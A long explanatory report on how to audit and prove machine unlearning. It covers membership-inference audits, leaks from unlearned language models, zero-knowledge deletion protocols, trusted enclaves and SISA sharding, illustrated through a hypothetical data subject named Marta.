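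In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) get more information from each run by having the auditor guess about many pieces of data at once. They divide a pool of training data into batches. In each run, the computer secretly picks half of the batches, trains a model on them together with the retain set, and then unlearns them. The model is never trained on the other half. The auditor examines the finished model and guesses which batches it was trained on. If unlearning worked perfectly, the auditor could do no better than chance.

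With six batches, there are 20 ways to choose three of them, so a random guess is right one time in 20. Sarmasarkar and colleagues prove that for δ = 0,

Pr[auditor identifies the exact choice] ≤ e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

The exponent contains 2ε because the auditor compares unlearned models with each other. Each is within ε of a model retrained on the retain set alone, so any two can be up to 2ε apart. If the auditor were right half the time, e^(2ε) would have to be at least 19, so ε would be at least 1.47, before allowing for sampling error. With more batches to choose from, a successful auditor can prove a larger ε. The auditor may also abstain on batches that are hard to judge.

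To make the guesses, the auditor first runs training and unlearning many times with known choices and records the models' confidence on each example. This is a form of membership inference, made stronger because the auditor knows the starting weights and the order of the training data.

### How certified and uncertified methods did

The experiments used two datasets. The first was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, in which 4,500 images were candidates for deletion. The second was the text of Shakespeare's plays, divided by speaking role, on which a small model learned to predict the next character of text. All the bounds hold with 95% confidence.

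Four methods without a valid certificate for these models did badly on CIFAR-100. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its error on the forget set, gave a lower bound of 79.5 when the pool was a random sample and 86 when it came largely from separate classes. Further training on the retain set alone gave bounds of 81.5 and 84. A third method, which alternates between the two, gave bounds from 0 to 66 on separate classes, depending on how often it switched. Even a limit of ε = 10 allows an observer to tell the two kinds of model apart 99.995% of the time, so differences between such high bounds mean little, and a method with a bound of 50 or 80 offers no useful guarantee.

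Ordinary accuracy tests would have made these methods look much better. After gradient ascent on the random sample, the model correctly classified 59% of the deleted images and 54% of images it had never seen, compared with 92% of the retained images. An auditor might conclude from these figures alone that the deletion had nearly worked.

The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method that comes with a proof. The method estimates a correction to the weights and adds noise, but its proof requires a bowl-shaped error function, which neural networks do not have. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied the method to a neural network, the audit detected the failure. A regulator who accepted the proof without checking its assumptions would have approved the worst result in the study.

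Two methods whose certificates do cover neural networks produced very small bounds. One limits the size of the weights and adds noise at every step. The other, rewind-to-delete, goes back to an earlier state of the model, trains from there without the deleted data and adds noise at the end. For the first method, the bound was about zero throughout, even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set the method's target to ε = 100,000.

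The near-zero bound is less reassuring than it looks, because a guarantee with ε = 100,000 permits practically anything and so cannot explain the result. The method may remove far more than can be proved, or the audit may not be sensitive enough. To investigate, Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited two mechanisms on models simple enough to analyze exactly. At a target of ε = 100, the audit's best bounds were about 11 for one and about 2 for the other. The gap was much smaller than for the neural networks, but the bounds were still far below the target.

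The Shakespeare results are another reason not to treat a low bound as a certificate. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested only uncertified methods on the text and found bounds from 0.17 to about 16. Gradient ascent, which had clearly failed on the photographs, had the lowest bound. Nobody has proved anything about how this method behaves on such a model, and the same audit could produce a different bound with other settings or a stronger membership test.

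The analysis also covers only δ = 0, while most certificates allow a small δ. In the simple example, allowing δ = 0.1 would lower the bound only from 4.1 to 3.9, but the proof for many batches is harder to extend. A high bound from the full audit is therefore a strong warning about a certificate that allows a small δ, but not a formal disproof.

Above all, the audit tests an algorithm in a laboratory, not a particular deployed model. Each setting with an uncertified method took 50 runs of training and unlearning to prepare the auditor and 10 more to test it. The design for certified methods requires 50 runs for each of the 20 possible choices and 100 for the test, or 1,100 in total. That many runs is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large commercial model. Marta would learn from the audit only whether her company had chosen a reasonable method. A regulator could use it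 to decide which methods to accept, rejecting those that fail on small models before anyone relies on them for large ones.

### Language models that pass the standard tests

Language models pose a different difficulty because there are many ways to ask for the same fact. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a study of models that appear to have forgotten information under standard tests but still produce it when researchers change the questions. The full paper is Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues' *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft.

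The study used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. Gupta and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on all 200 authors and then applied six unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors.

The main standard score, Forget Quality, compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the authors to be retained. It is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models' responses to the forget set. A score near 0 means the test found a clear difference, and a score near 1 means it found none. The last column gives the recovery rate, which is the share of attempts in which queries written to bring out the deleted answers did so. Gupta and colleagues measured it only after removing two authors, and only for the four methods that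 change the model's weights.

| Method | How it works | Forget Quality, 2 authors removed | Forget Quality, 20 authors removed | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Penalises the old answers, relative to the original model | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | A simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Penalises the old answers and rewards plausible alternatives | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
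| RMU | Redirects the model's internal representations of the deleted text | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | Adds learned values to each query; weights unchanged | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not measured |
| ICUL | Puts examples with a wrong answer before each query; weights unchanged | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not measured |

Before any unlearning, the recovery rate was 87.5%. The best of the four methods reduced it by only about 15 percentage points, even though three of them had Forget Quality scores above 0.9.

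The score may be part of the explanation. Two authors account for only 40 questions, and a statistical test on so few often misses real differences. A high p-value shows that the test failed to find a difference, but Forget Quality makes it easy to read this as proof that there is none. The standard scores were also inconsistent. After the removal of two authors, NPO and SimNPO both did well on Forget Quality, but on a measure based on membership inference, where zero is ideal, NPO scored 29 and SimNPO scored 4.

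The recovery rates depend on another language model, which scored the responses from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. A person checked ten of these judgements and found three wrong. In two, the judge had accepted a plausible but false answer, and in the third it had missed a real leak. Ten cases are too few to correct the overall rates, but they suggest that the rates could be far off.

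A bigger problem is that Gupta and colleagues compare the recovery rates with that of the original model, not with the rate for a model that never trained on the two authors, which would sometimes guess correctly. In the paper's main example, a model with a Forget Quality of 0.999 gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from the name. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain rates above 70%, but without that comparison we cannot tell how much of the 72.8% comes from training on the two authors.

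The result also depended heavily on how the questions were asked. When Gupta and colleagues simply translated them into seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 responses (about 3%) counted as leaks, although they measured leakage differently in this test. An auditor who tried only the translations would have concluded that the methods worked well.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticizes tests that rely on measures such as multiple-choice accuracy. These measures cover only a small part of what people do with a language model, and they can reflect accidental patterns in the questions instead of what the model has retained.

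### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the weights can look for the knowledge inside the model instead of relying on finding the right question. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), an audit of published models from eight unlearning methods, criticizes the usual evaluations for looking only at outputs and not at whether the knowledge is still accessible inside the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied individual neurons in public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous text about cybersecurity. They found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This work concerns removing a whole subject rather than one person's records, but a company could use similar unlearning methods to respond to a deletion request.

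An auditor can also test how easily the model relearns deleted facts by training it briefly on some of them. If the model recovers them quickly, the knowledge was probably still there. However, the training itself may teach the model those facts. A better design is to train the model on one group of deleted facts and test it on another group that cannot be worked out from the first. If the model also recovers facts from the second group, they must have been in the model already.

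This test also needs a retrained model for comparison, because a retrained model may recover too, as in Jang and colleagues' experiments with birds. An outsider who can only query a service usually cannot retrain the model behind it.

### The methods compared

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* compares these and other ways of checking a deletion. It separates tests of a model's behaviour from methods that examine its weights or training history. The table summarises its assessment, except for methods that rely on cryptography.

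| Method | Access needed | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks planted in advance, as in Athena | Usually queries only | None | Somebody must alter the data before training |
| Inputs altered after training to provoke a remembered response | Weights | None | Defences against manipulated inputs can make it unreliable |
| Membership inference | Usually queries only | None | Accuracy varies with the model and the test; often needs comparison models |
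| Reconstruction of deleted records | Queries or weights, depending on the method | None | Results vary with the model and the method |
| Accuracy on the forget set | Queries only | None | Cannot judge individual records; changes with training settings |
| Certified unlearning | Weights | A proved limit, (ε, δ) | Often assumes simple models; expensive; works only with particular training methods |
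| Recomputing a training log | Weights and the full log | Each step can be checked | Expensive to store and repeat; the log may be forged |

The table lists Athena without a guarantee because its calculated error rates describe only how reliably a user can detect the mark. No theorem shows that when the mark disappears, everything else has been removed too. Every method that relies on the model's behaviour has the same gap. The survey also warns that a dishonest provider can pass some of these tests while keeping the data's influence.

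An auditor can learn more by combining tests, since a model may pass one and fail another. But the provider should not choose which results to show. If a company ran five tests and reported only the one it passed, Marta would learn very little.

The two methods at the bottom of the table offer more, but they require access that outsiders rarely have. The guarantee of certified unlearning also applies only to models that the certified algorithm produced. A company could name such an algorithm in its reply to Marta without ever running it, and the algorithm's proof would still be valid.

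## Proving that the deletion procedure was carried out

A company that names a certified unlearning algorithm in its reply to Marta could also prove that it ran the algorithm. Thudi and colleagues recommended this approach, called verifiable computation, after showing that different data can produce the same weights. The company would not have to reveal its model or anyone's photographs, because cryptographers have found ways to prove statements about hidden data.

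### Hash functions, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, the cryptographic fingerprint mentioned earlier. The same photograph always has the same fingerprint, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can find two files that share a fingerprint.

A provider can therefore use a fingerprint as a commitment. Once it publishes the fingerprint of its training list, it cannot later switch to another list without anyone noticing. A bare fingerprint does not always keep the data secret, though. Anyone who knows that a file contains only a person's age can hash every possible age and see which fingerprint matches. Many commitment schemes prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the data.

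A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that committed data satisfy some condition without revealing the data. Suppose the weight in the one-weight model starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. One training step on the records 2, 3, 5 and 6 changes the weight to half their average, which is 2. The provider publishes one commitment to the records and another to the new weight. It then proves that it knows four numbers that match the first commitment and add up to eight times the committed weight. The records 1, 4, 5 and 6 would also give a weight of 2, but they don't match the first commitment.

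Such a proof system must let an honest provider always convince the checker, give a dishonest one practically no chance of proving a false statement, and reveal only that the statement is true.

To prove something about training, the provider must first express the whole computation as a long list of simple equations, which the checker then tests at random points. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a common method, the sumcheck protocol. For a sum of about a million terms, it takes 20 rounds. In each round the checker sends a random number and the provider answers with a short polynomial. A provider that starts from a wrong total has to send at least one wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, and the checker can choose among more than 10⁷⁵, so the check would almost certainly catch the wrong total.

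The provider can also derive the random numbers from a hash of its own earlier messages. It can then publish a single proof for anyone to check, without exchanging messages with a verifier. Cryptographers call short proofs of this kind SNARKs.

### A protocol for training and deletion

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, built the first protocol that uses such proofs for deletion. They explain its design by showing why three simpler ones fail. If the provider hands over its weights and training data, it can substitute other data that lead to the same weights. If it proves only that it ran the unlearning algorithm, it may have cheated earlier, when it trained the model. If it proves both steps, it can still put the deleted record back the next time it trains.

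The protocol therefore covers the model's whole history. Before it starts, the provider and the users agree on three functions, for setting up the model, training it and unlearning data. The provider keeps a list of training records and a list of deleted records. After every round, it publishes fingerprints of both lists, the model, and any other information it needs to continue, such as saved updates. Each record's fingerprint covers the user's identifier as well as the data.

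Suppose Marta's record is the 2 in the set of four, and the provider unlearns by retraining from zero:

| Round | Training list | Deleted list | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Setup | empty | empty | 0 |
| 1. Training | 2, 3, 5, 6 | empty | 2 |
| 2. Deletion of Marta's record | 3, 5, 6 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 3. Training with a new record, 8 | 3, 5, 6, 8 | 2 | 2.75 |

Only the provider sees these numbers. In round 0, the provider proves that it set up the model according to the agreed function. Anyone can confirm that both lists are empty by comparing their fingerprints with that of an empty list.

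In round 1, the provider proves that it applied the agreed training function to the previous state and the new records, and that this produced the model whose fingerprint it has published. The same proof shows that the deleted list has not changed and that none of the new records is on it. Marta checks the proof against the fingerprints from rounds 0 and 1.

In round 2, the provider proves that it applied the unlearning function and moved the requested records from the training list to the end of the deleted list. Marta checks this proof too, and receives a separate one about her own record.

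This second proof uses a hash chain. Let s be a public starting value and m the fingerprint of Marta's record. Once her record is on the deleted list, the list's fingerprint is H(s, m), where H is the hash function. Marta computes m from her own data, then computes H(s, m) and compares it with the fingerprint the provider published. If the provider had deleted another record with fingerprint n in the same round, the list's fingerprint would be H(H(s, m), n), and she would also need n. A match shows that her record is on the deleted list. The proofs from each round guarantee that the two lists share no records, so hers cannot be on the training list.

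Round 3 shows why the deleted list has to be permanent. If the provider tried to add Marta's 2 back along with the 8, it could not produce a valid proof, because the 2 is on the deleted list. But somebody has to check every later round. Eisenhofer and colleagues think it is enough if most users are honest and check the updates, so Marta could stop once she has confirmed her deletion. Users could also leave the checking to an auditor they trust.

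### What the protocol guarantees

The security definition describes a game in which a cheating provider tries to produce a complete history of commitments and proofs. The provider wins if every proof passes, including a user's proof that her record was deleted in some round, but the record is back in the training set in a later round. The protocol is secure if no provider with realistic computing power can win with more than negligible probability.

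Because outsiders see only fingerprints, the definition must also specify what data the provider actually used. It requires that, for any provider able to produce passing proofs, there is an algorithm that could extract the underlying datasets from that provider's computation. Nobody runs this algorithm in practice, but requiring that it exist rules out a provider producing convincing proofs without having matching data. Eisenhofer and colleagues proved that their protocol meets the definition if the hash function and the proof system are secure.

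The definition concerns which records are on the list, not how much they influence the weights, so it matters a great deal which unlearning function the users accept. One of the three functions that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested, amnesiac unlearning, saves the updates from each record and later subtracts them. The resulting weights are only approximately right, because later updates depended on the subtracted ones, but a provider could still prove that it had performed the subtraction. Eisenhofer and colleagues compare choosing a function to choosing an encryption method when a browser connects to a website. If the two sides agree on a weak method, following the protocol correctly will not protect them.

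### What the proofs cost

Eisenhofer and colleagues first measured a linear regression trained on 100 artificial records with ten values each. Training passed over the data three times, and the provider then deleted ten records. The experiment ran on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and 256 GB of memory.

| Unlearning method | Proving the training | Proving the deletion | Checking the deletion proof |
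|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Subtracting saved updates | 4 min 32 s | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Training to increase the error on the deleted records | 4 min 31 s | 53 s | 20 s |

Making and checking the proof that a particular record is on the deleted list each took less than a second.

The third deletion method, a form of gradient ascent, took the least time to prove but did badly in Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit on photographs. Retraining took more than five times as long to prove, so a rule that required only a valid proof would encourage providers to choose a weak method.

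The next table shows the resources needed to prove the training for other models and for a larger dataset from a public benchmark collection. In each case, training passed over the data three times.

| Model | Training data | Equations | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 100 records, 10 values each | 8.1 million | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 100 records, 10 values each | 9.0 million | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
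| Neural network, 2 hidden units | 100 records, 10 values each | 21.9 million | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Neural network, 4 hidden units | 100 records, 10 values each | 42.0 million | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |
| Linear regression | 554 records, 6 values each | 21.8 million | 13 min 36 s | 4 min 32 s |

The largest of these networks has roughly 50 weights. Proving time grew in proportion to dataset size, so proving a linear regression on a million records like those in the last row would take about 17 days, if the server had enough memory. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not report the size of the proofs.

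The provider can take over much of the checker's work. With another version of the same proof system, checking took less than a second, after a one-time preparation of about eight minutes on the user's side. But proving the training took about 34 minutes instead of four and a half. This version would suit a service with many users, since the provider makes each proof once and thousands of people may want to check it.

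### Deleting parts of records and resisting forged logs

*zkUnlearner* replaces the two lists with a mask. The provider commits to the full dataset once and never changes that commitment. It then commits to a second list that contains a 1 for every record to be kept and a 0 for every record to be deleted. In the training equations, it multiplies each record's contribution by the corresponding number. For the records 2, 3, 5 and 6, Marta's deletion gives the mask 0, 1, 1, 1, and the average gradient at a weight of 0 becomes

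(0 × (0 − 2) + 1 × (0 − 3) + 1 × (0 − 5) + 1 × (0 − 6)) / 3 = −4.67

With a learning rate of 0.5, this leads to the same weight of 2.33 as removing her record from the list.

A mask can also cover parts of a record. If each pixel has its own 0 or 1, Marta could have her face deleted from a group photograph while the rest of the picture stays in the training data. A related operation relabels a whole class, for example to correct mislabelled pictures. To make deletions permanent, the provider must combine each new mask with the previous one, so that a 0 can never turn back into a 1. This safeguard does not work for corrected labels, which may have to change in either direction.

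The mask stays secret, so other users cannot learn how many records the provider has deleted or which ones. The equations also keep the same structure after each deletion, so the provider does not have to repeat the special setup that some proof systems need for every new set of equations.

*zkUnlearner* also adds two defences against forging. The first stops the provider from choosing its own batches. A verifiable random function produces random numbers and a proof that the provider did not pick them, and these numbers determine which records go into each batch. With 1,024 records, one of them deleted, a forger could otherwise choose from about 3.3 × 10²³ possible batches of ten, but now has to accept the 103 batches that come up in each pass through the data. This makes a good match much less likely, but *zkUnlearner* gives no figure for the remaining probability.

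The second defence is to check for records that could stand in for the deleted one. At each step, the provider proves whether any record in the batch has almost the same gradient as the deleted record. If Marta's friend took a nearly identical picture, this test could flag it. It is less clear what the provider should do with a flagged record. The friend may want the picture to stay in the training data, and a malicious user could upload copies of other people's data and then demand that the provider delete everything similar.

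*zkUnlearner* criticises the older protocol by Eisenhofer and colleagues for working only when each training step uses the whole dataset, and for offering no protection against forged batches. The first criticism is wrong, since they trained on one record at a time. The second is partly fair, because the protocol does not test for near-duplicates, but it does fix the random seed among the agreed settings, which stops the provider from choosing new batches later.

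*zkUnlearner* reports measurements for a single training step on 50 records, using a computer with an Intel Core i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. Proving the step took 0.37 seconds for a linear regression with four inputs and 0.94 seconds for a small neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. The test for near-duplicates took 0.62 seconds on the linear regression. Checking a proof took 0.2 seconds, and each proof was 192 bytes long. The masks increased the number of equations by only 1.6% for the linear regression and 0.17% for the network.

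These figures cover one training step, whereas the much worse figures from Eisenhofer and colleagues cover a whole training run. Since the time needed grows in proportion to the number of steps, 1,000 steps of the small network would take about 16 minutes. The proof system also needs a trusted setup, which took 8.9 seconds. Somebody has to generate its parameters from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. The system that Eisenhofer and colleagues used has no such secret.

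### The largest models so far

The largest model for which anyone has measured a zero-knowledge proof of unlearning appears to be ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million weights. Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) produced the proof in *ZK-APEX* for an unusual situation in which a company sends a model to people's phones, and each phone adapts it to its owner's private data. The company later wants every phone to remove the influence of some of the company's original training data. Each phone's owner must then prove the deletion, and the company checks the proof.

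The company works out which weights matter most for the data to be deleted and publishes a list of them. The phone sets these weights to zero, then adjusts the others to preserve what the model learned from the phone's owner. The proof is manageable because it only has to show that the adjusted weights solve a set of linear equations, without repeating any training. Checking this is usually much easier than solving the equations.

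In the experiment, the company removed 33,600 images, or 2.6% of the training data. Accuracy on related images fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, almost the same as after retraining (50.1%), while accuracy on the owner's data barely changed. Generating the proof took two hours on a machine with 32 virtual processors and used 0.7 GB of memory. The proof was about 400 MB and took ten minutes to check. By extrapolating from small pieces of the computation, Maheri and colleagues made a rough estimate that proving a full retraining of the same model would take 25 million hours, or almost 2,900 years.

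The two-hour proof shows that the phone carried out the deletion procedure, but not that the procedure makes the model forget the data. Maheri and colleagues say this, and they measured forgetting separately with accuracy and membership tests, which cannot prove a deletion.

Researchers have produced proofs for much larger language models, but not proofs of deletion. VeriLoRA, according to Xia and colleagues, can prove one step of fine-tuning in which a small add-on is trained while the original weights stay fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, each proof takes about two to four minutes, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If Marta's data had entered a model only through such an add-on, the provider could retrain the add-on without them. At the slowest reported speed, proving 1,000 steps of that retraining would take about three days on one graphics processor. This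 approach would not help with data from the model's original training, which usually involves far more steps and changes all the weights.

These proofs require a lot of computing resources, largely for two reasons. First, AI chips are fast because they calculate with short, imprecise numbers, while many proof systems need exact arithmetic with 256-bit numbers. Second, the provider's proof has to cover every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, these results took up about 2.9 terabytes in total, and the system fits them onto one processor only by handling the layers one at a time.

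*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this work by proving how the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. An auditor chooses some inputs, and the provider proves that the committed model reaches a stated score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the computation that the system covers took 131 seconds. The amount of computation needed does not depend on how long training lasted. The proof would stop a provider from faking the results of an auditor's test, but the test would still have all the weaknesses of judging deletion by a model's behaviour.

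Some recent work uses the word "auditable" for much weaker evidence. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) studied language models with up to 8 billion weights. They measure how much less likely a model is to give the deleted answers after unlearning, compared with its answers about other data. When a method produces too small a difference, they train the model further to increase it. The provider computes this number itself, and the extra training directly targets it, so a good result is weak evidence of anything else. In their full system, the original model still drafts the answers, and a filter rejects drafts that seem to contain deleted information. By the definitions used here, the provider has added an output filter and has not removed the data's influence.

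### Trusted hardware

A provider can avoid most of the extra computation by running the deletion inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The enclave runs ordinary code, so the provider doesn't have to turn the training into equations. The processor signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded. Marta or an auditor can check the signature and compare the program with the one the provider agreed to use.

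In *Proof of Unlearning*, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) designed such a system with Intel's SGX enclaves. It builds on the method of splitting the data among separate sub-models, so the enclave has to retrain only those that used the deleted data. It also covers the predictions the service makes with the retrained model. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that the same approach would fit into their own protocol, with the enclave's signature replacing the SNARK.

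The checker now has to trust the enclave's design and the chip's manufacturer, which controls the keys behind the signatures. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by observing side effects such as patterns of memory use. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues add in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) that a signed statement shows which program the processor loaded, but does not guarantee that the program ran to the end without interference. Many enclaves also have too little memory for a large model, and training needs graphics processors, which older enclaves do not protect.

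A chip manufacturer usually has less to gain from a false deletion claim than the AI provider making the claim. For a large model, an auditor may therefore reasonably prefer a signature from an enclave to the provider's word, especially while a full cryptographic proof is impractical. The signature is less useful if the provider can physically tamper with its own machines.

### Deletion across many devices

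In federated learning, phones or hospitals train on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them into one model. Deletion then involves several parties that may not trust each other. The server has to show that it removed a hospital's contribution, and the other hospitals may have to show that they computed their new updates correctly. Those hospitals also want to know that their own contributions are still in the model.

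Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of evidence. Some commitments allow calculations on the hidden values, so the server could prove that it subtracted one hospital's update from the total. Enclaves could be used where proofs require too much computation, and tests of the finished model could check for remaining traces. The participants could also record a fingerprint of each model version on a shared ledger that no single party can alter. Some systems keep old versions so that a hospital can reverse its request, but those versions still carry the influence of the deleted data.

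### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose Marta's company gives her a valid proof that it removed her record from its training list and produced the new model with the agreed unlearning function. The company may still have undeclared copies of her photograph. The protocol recognises a record only by its exact data and user identifier, and the company assigns the identifiers. If it entered the same photograph twice under different identifiers, or changed one pixel in the second copy, that copy would have a different fingerprint and could stay on the list. The near-duplicate test in *zkUnlearner* could catch some of these copies, but only among the data the company has declared.

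The proof also covers only one series of models. The company may have trained another model on Marta's photograph before the protocol began, or copied the current one and continued to develop the copy elsewhere. It could have kept the version from before the deletion. Maheri and colleagues' system does not cover erasing old versions, because proving that somebody has destroyed a file is a separate and difficult problem.

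A company with two models could prove the deletion for one and use the other to answer customers. To rule this out, it would have to attach a proof to its answers that they came from the model with the published fingerprint. Such proofs are becoming faster to produce. For a language model with 13 billion weights, one system took 803 seconds to prove that 2,048 tokens had been processed correctly, or about 2.5 tokens a second. Xia and colleagues list a newer figure from a vendor, Attestable, of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. An auditor could further reduce the computation needed by requiring proofs for only a random sample of answers, provided that the company has to commit to each answer before it knows which ones the auditor will choose.

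Rounding can cause a different problem, because the guarantee of certified unlearning applies to exact numbers. Computers round numbers, and the errors can build up over many deletions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, point out that proving the right update ran does not show how far rounding has moved the result. They therefore check the released weights directly. For simple models, the correctly retrained weight θ solves Hθ = B, where H and B come from the retained data.

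Take H = 4 and B = 10, so that the correct weight is 2.5, and suppose the company releases 2.49. The checker doesn't need to solve the equation. It inserts the released weight, which leaves an error of 10 − 4 × 2.49 = 0.04, and multiplies this by a rough estimate of 1/H, say 0.24. The estimate itself is off by 1 − 0.24 × 4 = 0.04. The distance from the correct weight is then at most

(0.24 × 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.01

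Zhao and colleagues used this method for the final layer of a system built on a frozen language model with 3 billion weights. It does not cover data that influenced the frozen model. It also relies on the provider to run the check honestly, so an outsider would still need evidence that the provider used the right H and B.

The most serious gap is that the proof doesn't establish where the data came from. When Thudi and colleagues proposed verifiable computation, they warned that it would also need controls on the origin of the data, because a provider can run the correct procedure on a false list of data. For example, after deleting Marta's photograph, the company could add a "new" picture that is a slightly edited version of the old one. The proof would still pass because every calculation would be genuine.

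One remedy is to involve the people who supplied the data. In *zkUnlearner*, each data owner checks and signs the commitment to the mask for their own data, so the provider cannot secretly change which of their records it uses. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) propose a commitment that also covers the data's sources, licences and preparation. An auditor could then ask the provider to open individual entries and compare them with a contract or an original file. Both methods work for data from a known supplier. But if the provider collected Marta's photograph from the web, she had no identifier in its system and signed nothing, and the provider may have recorded only the address of a page that no longer exists.

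## Preparing a system for deletion before it is trained

If the company recorded only a dead web address for Marta's photograph, no proof system can make up for the missing record later. The fifth premise of the case for evidence generalises from such examples to the claim that a provider cannot show that it deleted data unless it built its system to do so. A provider that cannot afford to retrain from scratch in front of an auditor has to prepare its system before training starts.

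### Knowing which records went into which model

In the EDPB study *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, Shrishak calls data curation and provenance prerequisites for all the deletion methods the study covers. In practice, this means keeping an index that links each person to their records, each record to the dataset versions that contain it, and each dataset version to the training runs that used it and the models they produced.

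Suppose the index lists eight photographs of Marta, all in a dataset that the company used to train model A. The company later started model B from A's weights and trained it only on other people's pictures, but Marta's photographs still influence B through those weights. Without a record that B came from A, the company might retrain A without her photographs and honestly believe that the deletion was complete.

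The link from a person to their records is the hardest to build. Scraped photographs often have no name attached, although a face recognition company can search its files using a picture that Marta sends. A company that trains on text may find her name in thousands of documents, some about other people called Marta.

An auditor can test the index by picking training files at random and checking whether the index leads back to them. If the company published a commitment to the dataset before training, it also cannot shorten the list after a complaint. But the index shows only that a record was in the training data, not how the record changed the weights, so Shrishak considers provenance necessary but not sufficient.

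### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed the best-known method of making deletion cheaper in advance. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It has five steps:

1. The provider divides the training data at random into equal parts, called shards, so that each record is in exactly one.
2. It trains a separate sub-model on each shard. The sub-models never exchange updates, so a record can influence only one of them.
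3. It divides each shard into slices. It trains the sub-model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and saves the sub-model's state before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a query, it runs every sub-model and takes a majority vote or averages their confidence scores.
5. When somebody asks for deletion, it finds the record's shard and slice, loads the state saved before that slice, and repeats the rest of that sub-model's training without the record.

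Take 1,000,000 records in 20 equal shards, and ignore the slices for now. One deletion means retraining one sub-model on about 50,000 records, a twentieth of the work of a full retraining. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If 20 deletions fall on the shards at random, each shard escapes all of them with probability (19/20)²⁰, or about 0.36. The expected number of affected shards is therefore

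20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

and the company must retrain on about 64% of its data. The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of requests.

| Deletions | Shards affected, on average | Data to retrain on if handled together | Total if handled one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% | 25% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% | 300% |

The last row agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the speed-up disappears once a batch contains more than about three requests per shard.

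Grouping requests saves a lot of work, so the provider has a reason to wait, but Article 17 limits how long by requiring erasure "without undue delay". A company that handles requests monthly still saves about a third of the work each time if it receives 20 a month, but practically nothing if it receives 1,000.

Bourtoule and colleagues expected about one deletion request for every million records, a rate they inferred from a study of Google's experience with the right to be forgotten. That would mean one request in the example, but 1,000 for a dataset of a billion records, far too many for 20 shards. The estimate is also based on requests to remove search results, and demand for deletion from AI models could be quite different.

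### Slices and saved states

Slicing saves less than sharding. Suppose a shard has four slices, and the sub-model trains for equally many passes at each stage. The stages then take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work, or 10 in total. If the deleted record is in slice 3, the provider loads the state saved after slice 2 and repeats the last two stages, which takes 7 units. Averaged over the four slices, a deletion takes 7.5 units. With R slices, the average share of the work to repeat is

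2/3 + 1/(3R)

so even a very large number of slices saves at most a third. With 50 slices, one deletion in the example costs as much as training on about 33,700 records instead of 50,000. Slicing did not reduce accuracy in the experiments as long as the total training time stayed the same, but the provider has to store all the saved states.

### What sharding costs in accuracy

Each sub-model is trained on only a fraction of the data, which reduces accuracy much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, processing 39 deletions was only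 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs with the right answer among the model's top five guesses fell by more than 19 points.

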